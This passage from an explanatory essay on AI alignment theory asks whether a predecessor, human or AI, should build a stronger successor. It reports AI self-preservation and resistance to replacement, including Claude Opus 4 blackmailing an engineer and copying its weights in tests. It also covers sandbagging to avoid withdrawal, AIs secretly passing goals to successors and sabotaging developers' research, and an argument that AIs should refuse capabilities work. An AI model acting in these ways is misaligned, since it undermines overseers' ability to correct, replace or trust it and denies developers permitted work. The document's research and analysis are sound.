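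Sally wouldn't need to do this if she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, but she would then act like a maximizer anyway. Another commenter asked why a satisficer would change if it could reach its target as it is. Armstrong replied that it might not be able to. The argument shows that a satisficer may turn into a maximizer, and sometimes has to, but not that it always will.

Other commenters blamed the way Armstrong applied the target. He compared it with the *average* number of paperclips, so a tiny chance of an enormous number can be enough to meet it. For example, if the predecessor with 9 units had linear utility and a target of 9, it could accept a successor with a 0.1% chance of being faithful and a 99.9% chance of losing everything, since $0.001 \times 9{,}000 = 9$. If it instead counted every outcome above 9 as worth only 9, the same successor would be worth 0.009, and the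 predecessor would refuse it.

Armstrong answered that an agent with such a cap is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function. Both sides eventually agreed that their dispute was about words. The cap prevents reckless gambles, but it brings back the paperclip AI's reason to keep checking.

A satisficer might also build a maximizer instead of becoming one. A commenter pointed out that a simple way to reach a target is often to make a machine that gathers as many resources as possible, and the machine may keep going after its maker is satisfied. This is a serious danger for a predecessor, because its target gives it no reason to care what else the machine does. Another commenter thought a satisficer might be less dangerous than a maximizer because it could make modest demands, which are less likely to provoke opposition than an attempt to take over the world.

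### How much of the future a bounded view requires

If humanity is the predecessor, it isn't obvious whether its values are bounded. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) asked how different moral views would rate the futures that people might reach. They called a future near-best, or a "eutopia", if it is worth more than 0.9 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1.

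They measure value with gambles. A future is worth 0.8 if having it for certain is exactly as good as an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction. Suppose a faithful successor would bring about the best feasible future and a divergent one would be as bad as extinction. Then the value of carrying on without a successor equals the probability of faithfulness at which creating one breaks even. Someone who thinks humanity's future without a successor would be nearly as good as possible should therefore want to be almost certain that a successor would be faithful before creating it.

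Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if many of the likely futures are near-best by its standards, and fussy if few are. If value rises in proportion to resources, the view is fussy. There are about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than almost all others, so even a society that used every galaxy would have to devote nearly all its resources to something very close to the single best use to reach a near-best future.

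They argue that most bounded views are fussy too, even though a bound seems to let an inefficient civilization make up for its inefficiency by being large. The bound may apply to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many civilizations that humans will never meet. Suppose the predecessor with 9 units still has utility $R/(R+1)$, but $R$ now includes a million units that exist elsewhere whatever it does. Its break-even probability falls from 90% to 0.1%, the same as with linear utility, because its choice now changes $R$ by only a small fraction, and the utility curve is almost straight over that range.

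The bound could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that someone with this view may prefer an option even when an alternative gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. Such a view may still be fussy, depending on how it combines good and bad things.

Suppose a predecessor with bounded goals applies the bound to good and bad things separately, and a flourishing civilization around one star is enough to get halfway to the upper limit. Suppose also that a civilization spreads across $10^{22}$ stars, and one part in $10^{22}$ of its resources, about one star system's worth, produces something bad. If good and bad count equally, this removes at least half of the possible value, however good everything else is.

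Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the bound solves this, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that the resulting view is probably easygoing. But they find it strange, because if a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced many more galaxies of happiness, adding one happy star system would turn a future no better than extinction into one that achieves most of the possible value.

Even if *No Easy Eutopia* is right that most views are fussy, it doesn't follow that humanity should refuse a successor, because a future far short of the best can still be better than carrying on without a successor. Its sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), adds that a narrow target isn't necessarily unlikely to be hit if someone aims at it. Aeroplanes are common, for example, because people design them to fly, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that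 does.

### Whether utility should have a bound

The main argument for a bound is that linear utility leads to extreme gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a utopia in which a hundred billion people live happily in the solar system. Someone with a linear view should think this utopia less valuable than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. They could still have a rule against taking such gambles, since valuing a gamble more doesn't commit them to choosing it. But a predecessor that only maximizes expected utility has no such rule, so it would take the gamble and hand over to a successor that was almost certain to destroy everything it cared about.

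The main counterarguments concern bad outcomes. If utility has a lower limit, someone whose world is already close to it might accept any amount of extra suffering in return for something slightly good. If utility has an upper limit but no lower one, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one. Forethought warns that a risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something even worse. A predecessor with the same attitude might prefer to have no successor, and might not want to carry on itself either.

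Preferring $394 to the universe at almost the same odds also looks irrational. Forethought agrees that it seems unwise, but replies that the preference is consistent, so nobody could exploit it to drain the agent's money. Repeating the bet doesn't undermine the preference either. With many kinds of risk aversion, an agent that refuses a good bet once might accept a thousand independent copies of it, because the wins and losses would tend to even out. An agent with the function Forethought recommends would refuse all the bets together if it would refuse each one alone, so it has no obvious reason to become less cautious.

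If a predecessor is unsure whether its utility should be bounded, its break-even probability depends heavily on how it scales the bounded and unbounded utility functions. Suppose the one with 9 units gives equal weight to $R$ and $R/(R+1)$. If it rescales them so that 9,000 units are worth the same on both, its break-even probability is about 45%. If it uses the formulas as they stand, so that a very small first amount of resources is worth the same on both, the probability is 0.11%.

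Moorhouse and MacAskill find the first kind of rescaling implausible because it depends on how much there is to gain. About a century ago, astronomers discovered that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone using that method would then have had to cut the unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been. They draw no firm conclusion, but they think the better methods give the unbounded view more influence over choices where nothing worse than extinction is at stake.

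## Successors that optimize less, answer to correction or share power

The fragility argument usually assumes a single successor that optimizes as hard as it can and that nobody can correct. A builder could instead aim for a successor that optimizes less, accepts correction or shares power. The resulting world would be less optimized only for the successor's goals, and if those are slightly wrong, the predecessor may prefer it that way. This responds to a doubt Carlsmith raises, that a less optimized world sounds like a worse one.

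### Choosing at random from the best trusted actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, $\gamma$, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by its own utility function and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 1$ it imitates the person. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to the trusted actions.

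Narrowing the choice to a fraction $q$ of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most $1/q$. If $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer picks action $a$, then $Q(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$. Now let $c(a)$ be the harm that the action does by the predecessor's standards, which is never negative. Multiplying by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

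So a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does at most 100 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. If a person doing the job causes $50 of damage a day on average, the quantilizer causes at most $5,000 a day on average. If one trusted action in a billion is a catastrophe, the chance that the quantilizer picks a catastrophe is at most one in ten million. The predecessor doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, because the bound holds for every possible $c$.

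MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI tasked with reducing cancer rates. A maximizer might do it by giving people some other fatal illness first, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if such a plan is very improbable under the trusted distribution. For the same reason, a quantilizer may avoid handing its work to a maximizer, which a satisficer might do.

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same bound scores better by the agent's own utility function. No action can have a probability above $\gamma(a)/q$, so the agent does best by giving the top actions as much probability as the bound allows. *When to use quantilization* points out that a maximizer with a penalty for unusual actions, which might seem simpler to build, tends to settle on one action, and there is no limit to the hidden harm that action might do.

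### What a quantilizer gives up

The earlier proxy misjudged only one answer in a million, scoring it +10 when it was worth −10. The table shows how a quantilizer would do with that proxy when an ordinary answer is worth 0 on average.

| $q$ | Limit on expected harm, as a multiple of the trusted distribution's | Chance of a bad answer | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.001% | 1.8 |
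| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01% | 2.7 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1% | 3.8 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 10% | 3.1 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 100% | −10.0 |

With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer gets a little over half of the 4.9 that a faithful successor would average by taking the best of a million answers, and it has to generate about 100 answers for each one it uses. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, argues that this is probably not competitive, because the number of answers needed grows much faster than the benefit. Halving $q$ doubles both that number and the possible harm, but adds only one bit of optimization.

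The best value of $q$ in the table is 0.0001, but the predecessor could identify it only if it knew how rare the bad answers were. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can find the point where optimization turns harmful in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit set on principle. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead proposes subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unlike a model's typical ones. This works only if the penalty is large enough to cancel the errors on strange answers without ruling out the good ones.

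### When the bound is useless

Limiting a successor to a hundred times the expected harm of the trusted distribution gives little protection if ordinary actions already do a lot of harm. Suppose 99% of them do 1,000 units of good that the successor's utility function ignores, and 1% do 99,000 units of harm that it also ignores. These cancel out on average, so a person acting normally does no net harm. But if the harmful 1% score highest, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ always picks one of them. The bound still holds, because the expected harm of ordinary actions, not counting the good, is 990 units, and the quantilizer does exactly 100 times that.

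Human actions may well be like this if small choices have large effects that a superintelligence could predict and people can't. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that when the ignored effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation offers any guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but there is a limit to how bad they can be, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximizing, never from a quantilizer in between.

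Repeated choices also weaken the bound. An agent that makes 20 decisions with $q = 0.5$ could make a harmful sequence about a million times more likely than it would otherwise be. Taylor imagined an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, while a computer elsewhere records each trade as a one or a zero and eventually runs the record as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but a million of them could encode a dangerous AI. Applying the method to whole plans instead of single decisions restores the bound, though it makes good plans harder to find.

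Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games where the agent's score was a poor guide to the designer's aim. In one, the agent controlled a hopping robot and earned points for leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned until the robot fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three games. They clearly beat agents that imitated human players only in the hopping game with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

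Someone also has to supply the trusted distribution. A language model trained on human writing could describe how a good person would do a task, but *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that the harder one selects among its answers, the stranger the authors it simulates become. One might be a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. A commenter replied that a quantilizer only has to be safer than a maximizer, and was more concerned that the trusted distribution might be unsafe to begin with.

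A quantilizer that draws on the predecessor's own actions can only take actions the predecessor might have taken. It might usefully match the predecessor's best work, but it won't deliver a thousandfold gain unless one of the predecessor's actions already would.

### Leaving everything else alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered a successor that must leave unchanged the attributes missing from its utility function. The designers give it the human utility function with the missing attributes fixed at their current values. Its utility then equals human utility in every state it is allowed to reach, so any increase in its utility is an equal increase in theirs.

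This makes a large difference in the example of happiness and beauty, where the successor cared only about happiness and finished with a world worth 4.25. If it has to leave beauty alone and starts at $(3, 3)$, it raises happiness to 3.58, for a total of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. If it starts at $(2, 2)$, the total is 6.

The difficulty is keeping things unchanged when nobody has listed them. Researchers have tried to penalize changes to the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that doing this reliably will remain hard. A successor that is allowed to change very little also can't achieve much.

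### Correcting the successor as it goes

The other remedy lets the human look at the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new utility function or switch it off. This isn't enough if the robot may behave as badly as its instructions allow, because it could destroy a huge amount of something left out of its utility function for a tiny gain in something included, before anyone had time to react. With such a robot, the best outcome the human can guarantee is no gain, by switching it off immediately.

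Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it never wastes resources and sacrifices an attribute only to gain more of those it is pursuing. They also assume that human utility is concave and the cost function convex, which roughly means that extra units of an attribute are worth less and less and take more and more resources. The human then needs to know the sensitivity of each attribute,

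$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. Their third theorem says that if the robot's utility function covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and freezes the rest at their current values, then every improvement by the robot's standards is an improvement by human standards, as long as the world stays close enough to where it started.

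Suppose the world has 2 units of happiness and 4 of beauty, which uses all 20 units of resources and is worth 6. A small increase in resources would raise happiness four times as much as beauty, so the predecessor tells the successor to pursue happiness. The world improves until happiness and beauty are both 3.32, then gets worse. Its value is back to 6 when happiness reaches 4, and falls to 4.25 by the time no beauty is left.

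If happiness rises by half a unit a year and the predecessor checks every year, it finds a world worth 6.62 after three years and can tell the successor to change course. If it checks every five years, the beauty is already gone by the first check. A successor that works ten times as fast would remove all the beauty in less than six months, so even annual checks would come too late.

In general, the robot's speed multiplied by the time between corrections must be smaller than the region in which the theorem holds. The guarantee also fails once any attribute left out of the robot's utility function is as sensitive as those in it. Combining the two remedies removes this limit. If the robot trades only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one, keeps everything else fixed and gets a new pair at each step, the world converges on the best state for humans. But this requires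 an efficient robot that can leave the rest of the world alone, and a human who always knows which attributes currently matter most.

In the model, a predecessor that checks too late can still order the successor to restore the beauty. A real successor might have destroyed something irreplaceable, or might protect its current goals by refusing new orders. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the robot must not interfere with the human's ability to adjust its utility function, but they assume this in their model and don't explain how to achieve it.

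Humans could also lose the ability to correct a successor even if it never refuses correction. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that as AIs replace human work and thought, they weaken voting, consumer choice and the other means by which people keep the economy and the state serving their interests. Humans could then keep all their formal powers of correction, but using them would no longer change much.

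### A successor that wants its predecessor to stay in control

Steve Byrnes, replying to Grace's post on fragility, suggested building a successor that wants people to be able to correct it. An AI that understood and respected people's desire for autonomy and control would ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could change course later, even if the AI had become powerful very quickly. Researchers call an agent that accepts such correction corrigible. Turner added that the AI's power would in effect become ours, so human values would still shape the future.

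If this works, the successor's other goals can be quite wrong without ruining everything. The predecessor still makes the important decisions and has a far more capable agent to carry them out, so it hasn't really been replaced.

But the builders could also copy respect for the predecessor's control incorrectly. A successor might treat silence as permission, or care about getting a "yes" and learn to phrase its requests so that people always agree. Yudkowsky thinks such respect is unnatural for a powerful agent, because an AI that doesn't want exactly what people want has a reason to take control from them.

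*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) analyzes a design that ranks deference and similar safety values far above the AI's task. It shows that violations of these values grow in proportion to errors in what the AI has learned and in how well it acts on what it learned, and shrink as the designers widen the gaps between the ranks. A small error in copying these values therefore does limited harm instead of losing everything. However, the result doesn't establish how large the errors will be. Its guarantee that people benefit overall also relies on an overseer who shuts the AI down whenever the task looks likely to do more harm than good.

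An error in this trait is in one way better than an error in the successor's other goals, because the trait itself can help repair it. If a successor mistakes silence for permission but still stops when told to, the predecessor can explain the mistake after the first incident. This doesn't help if the first incident is irreversible or if the error is in the successor's willingness to stop.

### A balance of power among successors

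Suppose many successors take over together, each with goals slightly different from the predecessor's. Carlsmith asked whether the predecessor should expect a better future from them than from only one such successor. He noticed that many people feel it should, but he couldn't find a strong argument for this.

The argument against sharing power among several successors is that it may not help the predecessor. If the successors divide the universe and each optimizes its own part, the result is like a universe with paperclips in one region, staples in another and thumbtacks in a third. Someone who doesn't care about office supplies gains nothing from the variety. The successors might instead bargain to reach a single compromise goal and pursue it together, as Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to be able to do. The predecessor would then be in the same position as with one successor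 whose goals are slightly wrong.

Dividing power among more successors can raise the chance that at least one is faithful. Suppose each of 100 successors has an independent 1% chance of being faithful, and each gets a hundredth of the resources. The chance that at least one is faithful is 63%, but it would probably control only 1% of the resources. For a predecessor whose utility is linear in resources, the expected value is the same as with a single successor. For the predecessor with utility $R/(R+1)$ and a total of 9,000 units at stake, expected utility rises from 0.01 to 0.63, which is still below the 0.9 it would get by carrying on with its 9 units.

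Successors built the same way would probably share the same mistakes, so the hundred chances would be much less independent. Carlsmith points out that this reply also changes the question, because he was asking about a world in which *nobody* has the predecessor's exact goals.

He considered whether rivals might prevent each other from optimizing to extremes, so that each gets only 90% of its possible utility instead of 99.9999%. But he couldn't think of a convincing example, and an agent with rivals still does the best it can with the options it has. Agents with different values might also improve the future by constantly having to deal with each other, as people in a society do. He thought this idea was worth exploring, but it isn't clear why the result would be better by an outsider's standards.

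A commenter answered with the example of a completely selfish person, whose values differ from everyone else's and who is millions or billions of times less powerful than the rest of the world combined. Other people could easily take everything this person owns, but laws, moral norms and respect for others usually stop them. The commenter hoped that AIs with the wrong goals would similarly leave people some autonomy and enough resources for a decent life.

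This shows that a large difference in power doesn't have to ruin the weaker side. But the selfish person keeps some property and legal rights, so the example doesn't cover a predecessor with no power at all. The protection also comes from people who mostly want such laws for themselves. AIs could have laws that protect AIs from each other and leave humans out.

Another commenter thought that agents might value boundaries for their own sake. Each agent would then want the others to run their own parts of the future, and would even help defend those parts. Values that included this respect wouldn't be fragile, because a successor would leave its predecessor's part alone however much their other goals differed. The commenter wasn't sure the respect would survive, because agents might reject it after thinking about their values for long enough.

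Competition could also make things worse by favouring successors that care only about spreading. A commenter on a talk by Carlsmith put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at around 80%, and guessed that leaving such "locusts" unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. These figures are one person's judgement about a kind of warfare nobody has seen, and they concern agents that already hold territory. A predecessor with no territory would have to rely on some defender wanting something it values.

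## Whether an AI would accept a stronger successor

An AI that could build a stronger version of itself would face much the same choice as the people who built it. Many forecasts of disaster assume that it would go ahead, and that each version would build a better one until nobody could control the result. The law professor Peter Salib argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to.

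He borrows three premises from the usual argument that humans should worry about AI: Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, convergent instrumental goals, and the difficulty of giving a capable system exactly the goals you want. None of them depends on the builder being human. In his first illustration, a paperclip AI builds a more powerful system and tells it to collect steel. The new system starts taking apart the hardware the paperclip AI runs on, and destroys the paperclip AI when it resists.

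The successor could also be the same AI after it retrains itself. If retraining changed its goals, the new version would try to keep the new goals, so the AI could object only before the change.

### Why copying the objective may not help

An AI seems to have an advantage over people in passing its goals to a successor. Nobody can write down human values, but a paperclip AI's objective function, the formula that scored it during training, is code that it can copy into its successor.

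Suppose the function gives the AI credit only for paperclips it makes itself. If the AI copies the function into a successor, the successor gets credit only for paperclips the successor makes. The functions are identical, but the two machines now compete for the same metal. Say the original makes 10 paperclips a day, and the successor takes over its factory and makes 10,000. Total production rises a thousandfold, but the original's own count drops from 10 to zero. Salib expects goals like this to be the default, because a system learns very little from a reward that arrives whenever anybody makes a paperclip.

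The AI could avoid the rivalry by having both systems share an objective function that produces a single score. Salib objects that the AI may not care about its objective function. A system can learn to value something that only correlated with reward in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. One AI learned to open chests with keys in an environment that always had more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

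An AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. If it trains a successor with the same reward function, the successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but without the bending that the first AI values. The first AI also can't copy this value directly into the successor, because it is spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

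An AI could avoid retraining by making millions of exact copies of itself. But if the AI values the metal that *it* bends, every copy is another rival. This problem depends on how the goal refers to its owner, since a copy that valued the metal bent by the original machine would be a helper. Salib thinks that moving to faster hardware is less risky than retraining, though the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice, and a mind running at enormous speed might develop new priorities.

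### Three abilities and the order in which they arrive

According to Salib, an AI's behavior depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor's goals with its own. The table shows what he expects the AI to do for each order.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognize, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then stops until it can align | Moderate |
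| Improve, align, recognize | Improves without stopping | High |
| Recognize, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Recognize, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognize, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognize | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier abilities usually come first. To see the danger, an AI only has to know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself, it must also be good at machine-learning research. Alignment is harder still, since there seem to be far more ways to build a capable system with the wrong goals than one with the right goals. Human abilities show the same pattern, since most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, a few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

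Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off for a while at around human ability, at least if AIs could decide. People would then have a fair chance of solving alignment first. He also argued that some of the more dangerous orders in which AIs might gain abilities would give people reason for hope. If AIs were likely to learn alignment before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon.

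The argument seems weakest in the step from recognizing the risk to refusing. Salib noted that GPT-4 could already explain the risk, including the risk to an AI from its own successors. Developers have since used models to help build newer ones, so explaining the argument doesn't make a system act on it. The system would also need lasting goals of its own and some influence over what happens. Salib recognizes part of this, since he excludes tools with no awareness of their goals from his argument. He regards people using such tools to improve AI as a serious danger.

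### Gans's model of a paperclip AI that holds back

The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). His model is a "jungle" economy in which a stronger agent can take everything that a weaker one has. An agent that switches on an AI has a control problem, and loses everything it has, if the AI is stronger, has different interests, and wants more resources than the agent and everyone weaker hold.

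Gans makes two assumptions about self-improvement:

1. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals. He supports this with the old economic case for specialization.
2. Gaining power requires capabilities for accumulating power.

Together they mean that a paperclip AI can become powerful only by switching on a specialist whose sole goal is power. The specialist would spend all its resources on gaining more power and none on making paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this, so it never switches the specialist on. For the same reason, neither does any research AI it employs.

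Salib calls the model excellent but says that it relies on strong assumptions, including that the AI can't solve alignment. Gans doesn't list that assumption, but it is built into the specialist's utility function. If the paperclip AI could build a specialist that sought power for the sake of paperclips, the two would have the same interests, so there would be no control problem and the paperclip AI would switch the specialist on. The model therefore shows how an AI would treat a successor with different goals, but not that a successor's goals have to differ.

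### Whether AIs could avoid a race

An AI that fears stronger successors may still build one if it expects a rival to do so first. People have this problem too, but Salib thinks AIs could handle it better because they might show each other their code, an AI could predict a rival that was an exact copy of itself, and there would be very few of them at first.

He adds that the race may be easier to avoid than people assume. In a prisoner's dilemma, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, but in a stag hunt it is better only if the rival is likely to build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each AI gets 10 if both hold back and 3 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If an AI thinks its rival will hold back with probability $q$, then holding back is worth $10q$ and building is worth $5q + 3(1-q)$. Holding back is better when $q$ is above 37.5%,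 so the AIs don't need to trust each other completely.

Showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it, which Salib admits may be hard. He also says that nobody can read goals out of a neural network, which is part of why an AI can't trust its successor. An AI that learned to read its rivals' goals could probably check its successor's goals too, and would then have less reason to reject a stronger one.

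He also imagines AIs preventing *people* from building stronger systems by corrupting research data, adding bugs or faking results that lead to dead ends. In his account, this might protect humanity from systems it would otherwise build, but it would mean that AIs were already sabotaging their developers. An AI whose goals differed from humanity's would also have a reason to block safe successors, because a successor faithful to humanity would not share its goals.

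### Whether an AI could build a successor it trusts

In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, David Manheim addressed a version of the argument to near-future AIs. He told them that a model that helps build the next one is creating a replacement rather than improving itself, and that the company will try to choose the replacement's goals and then discard the older model.

A commenter on Manheim's essay doubted that the AI's position was as bad as ours. The commenter guessed that the first AI to match a top human researcher would find it fairly easy to become much more capable while staying acceptably similar. It could run and experiment with its own program and the process that created it. The best methods known for building a researcher would be the ones that had just produced it, so they would already work for minds like its own. It might begin by choosing better material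 to learn from. An AI could also test each change on a copy and keep a backup, which people can't do with their own minds.

An AI could also build stronger successors in small steps. The online essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that AIs about as able as people might start by building something slightly more capable, which is close to the problem people face now. But if each step has a 99% chance of preserving the AI's goals, the chance that fifty steps in a row preserve them is 61%.

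A 61% chance of a faithful successor would be more than enough for many AIs. Salib mostly treats fear of a misaligned successor as a sufficient reason to refuse, but an AI should refuse only if the chance of a faithful one is below its break-even probability. That probability may be far lower than 61% unless the AI already has most of what it wants.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite view to Salib's. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any aim. They expect such an AI to fix whatever it regards as a flaw, including some of its own drives. For example, an AI with something like curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. Such an AI could welcome a successor that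 lacked some of its present drives.

The book also tells a story about an AI called Sable, which takes a middle course between accepting a stronger successor and refusing one. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable experiments with versions of itself that are smarter only in narrow fields and altered to follow orders, and builds one that specializes in biomedicine. It also breaks into its developer's systems and overwrites a smaller model with weights it chose. The story is fiction, but it shows a gap in Gans's argument, because an obedient specialist can make its predecessor more capable without wanting power for itself.

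None of this would protect people, because an AI that learned to align successors with its own goals would lose its reason for caution even if those goals differed from people's. Simple goals might also be easier to copy and check than complicated ones. If so, concern about changed goals would hold back an AI with humane values for longer than one whose only goal was to make paperclips.

### When refusing achieves nothing

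Suppose that 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a successor, but the last one doesn't care whether its goals survive. It builds the successor, which soon outcompetes the others despite their refusal. Such indifference is arguably very rare among agents with lasting goals, but an AI may have no goals beyond its current task. A present-day agent asked to speed up some code will usually just try to do it, even if the code will help train its replacement.

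An AI that cares about its goals might still accept a stronger successor because it misjudges the risk. A commenter on Manheim's essay expected AIs to face pressure to believe whatever made them productive, including that current alignment techniques would probably work on their successors. Another commenter replied that people race ahead largely because they are unsure how real the danger is, and that AIs would settle the question faster as they learned to think more clearly.

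In any case, the decision may belong to the developers. Manheim concedes that if a model refuses, its company can punish the refusal or keep trying until a model cooperates. A commenter added that an irresponsible developer could get AIs to do this work by using control techniques, which are meant to stop them from deliberately underperforming. One reply was that training away refusals might not work well if the model could tell training from real use.

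A model may have reason to help build its successor if the developers will replace it whatever it does. Suppose carrying on would be worth 10 to the model, and a successor built without its help would be worth nothing. If the model helps, it has a 5% chance of passing on enough of its goals to make the successor worth 100, so helping is worth 5. A model that is free to carry on should therefore refuse, since 5 is less than 10. If it is certain to be replaced, refusing gets it nothing, so it should help and try to influence the result. One commenter imagined a series of models doing this, each secretly passing a goal on to the next. Fear of a successor with different goals could therefore make a controlled AI eager to help but untrustworthy.

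Several commenters had seen refusals in tabletop exercises, where people play governments, companies and AIs. In one, all the AIs were misaligned, and they declined to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. In another, an American AI would not work on capabilities until people it trusted were in charge, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress. These games show which arguments people find natural when they imagine being an AI. One participant thought their game had been unrealistic.

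### What models do when they learn they will be replaced

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails implying that the company would soon take it offline and replace it with a new AI, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The testers told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They left it only two options, to accept the replacement or to blackmail the engineer.

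Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs when the emails stated that its replacement was more capable and shared its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement didn't share its values. Anthropic doesn't give the higher rate, but the increase can be at most 16 percentage points.

The direction of the difference fits the argument, but the first number is too high. An agent that cared only about its goals should welcome a stronger successor that shared them, and should not blackmail anyone to prevent the replacement. The model may have doubted what the emails said about its replacement's values. It may also have valued its own survival somewhat, or treated the scene as a story in which an AI fights back. The test can't separate these explanations. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers.

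Another behaviour followed the mismatch more closely. In a few tests, Claude Opus 4 took fictional opportunities to copy its weights to an outside server. It generally did this when it was about to be retrained in ways that were extremely harmful and contrary to its values, and when the server belonged to people prepared to handle such cases safely. In one example, the model found evidence that its developers were going to turn it into a military system for the Russian mercenary company Wagner. The model was resisting a successor with much worse goals, as Salib would predict, but the behaviour was rare and the scenarios were deliberately extreme.

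A model's obedience can also look like self-preservation. If its instructions stated that it had already escaped, the model generally continued the plan that a past instance of itself seemed to have left. Anthropic attributed this to too much deference, because the model was treating its past self as a user whose instructions it should follow. Apollo Research, which tests AIs for deception, found that an early version of the model could deliberately underperform when it learned that high scores would lead to its withdrawal. That version was also far too willing to obey harmful instructions.

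The nearest thing to evidence about how a model would act when building a successor is its behaviour in ordinary work. When Claude Opus 4 took part in AI safety research, Anthropic saw no sign that concern for its own survival affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic also thought it was unlikely to have missed many subtle attempts at self-preservation, because all the attempts it found were obvious. This is evidence against a strong general drive to resist replacement in that model, but it is weaker evidence about a model that believes its work will produce a successor with different goals.

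### One upgrade, judged from both sides

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) describes a test that involves no blackmail or threats. It has 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace one AI with another whose average benchmark score is up to five percentage points higher. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the AI in use and once as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the current AI when it played that AI, but recommended switching when it played the replacement.

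The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It was 78% for a version of Grok 4 and 61% for GPT-5.2, but 20% for GPT-5.1 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Biased models cited switching costs and operational risks when they were cast as the AI in use, then dismissed the same costs when cast as its replacement. As a check, models also judged the upgrade as outsiders. Those verdicts consistently agreed with the ones they gave as the replacement, while their verdicts as the AI in use differed, especially in the most biased models.

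The table shows how extra sentences in the instructions changed the rate for two versions of the model Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before it answers.

| Added to the instructions | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 33% |
| The company will compare answers with a competitor | 81% | 39% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 68% | 17% |
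| Put the company's utility above your own interests | 48% | 27% |
| Accept replacement | 32% | 3% |

Resistance fell when the successor seemed to be a continuation of the model, and rose slightly when it was a competitor. But Migliarini and colleagues varied only the successor's identity and did not specify its goals, which may be quite different in a fine-tuned version or very similar in a competitor. The reasoning version's results are also unreliable, since its baseline rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points.

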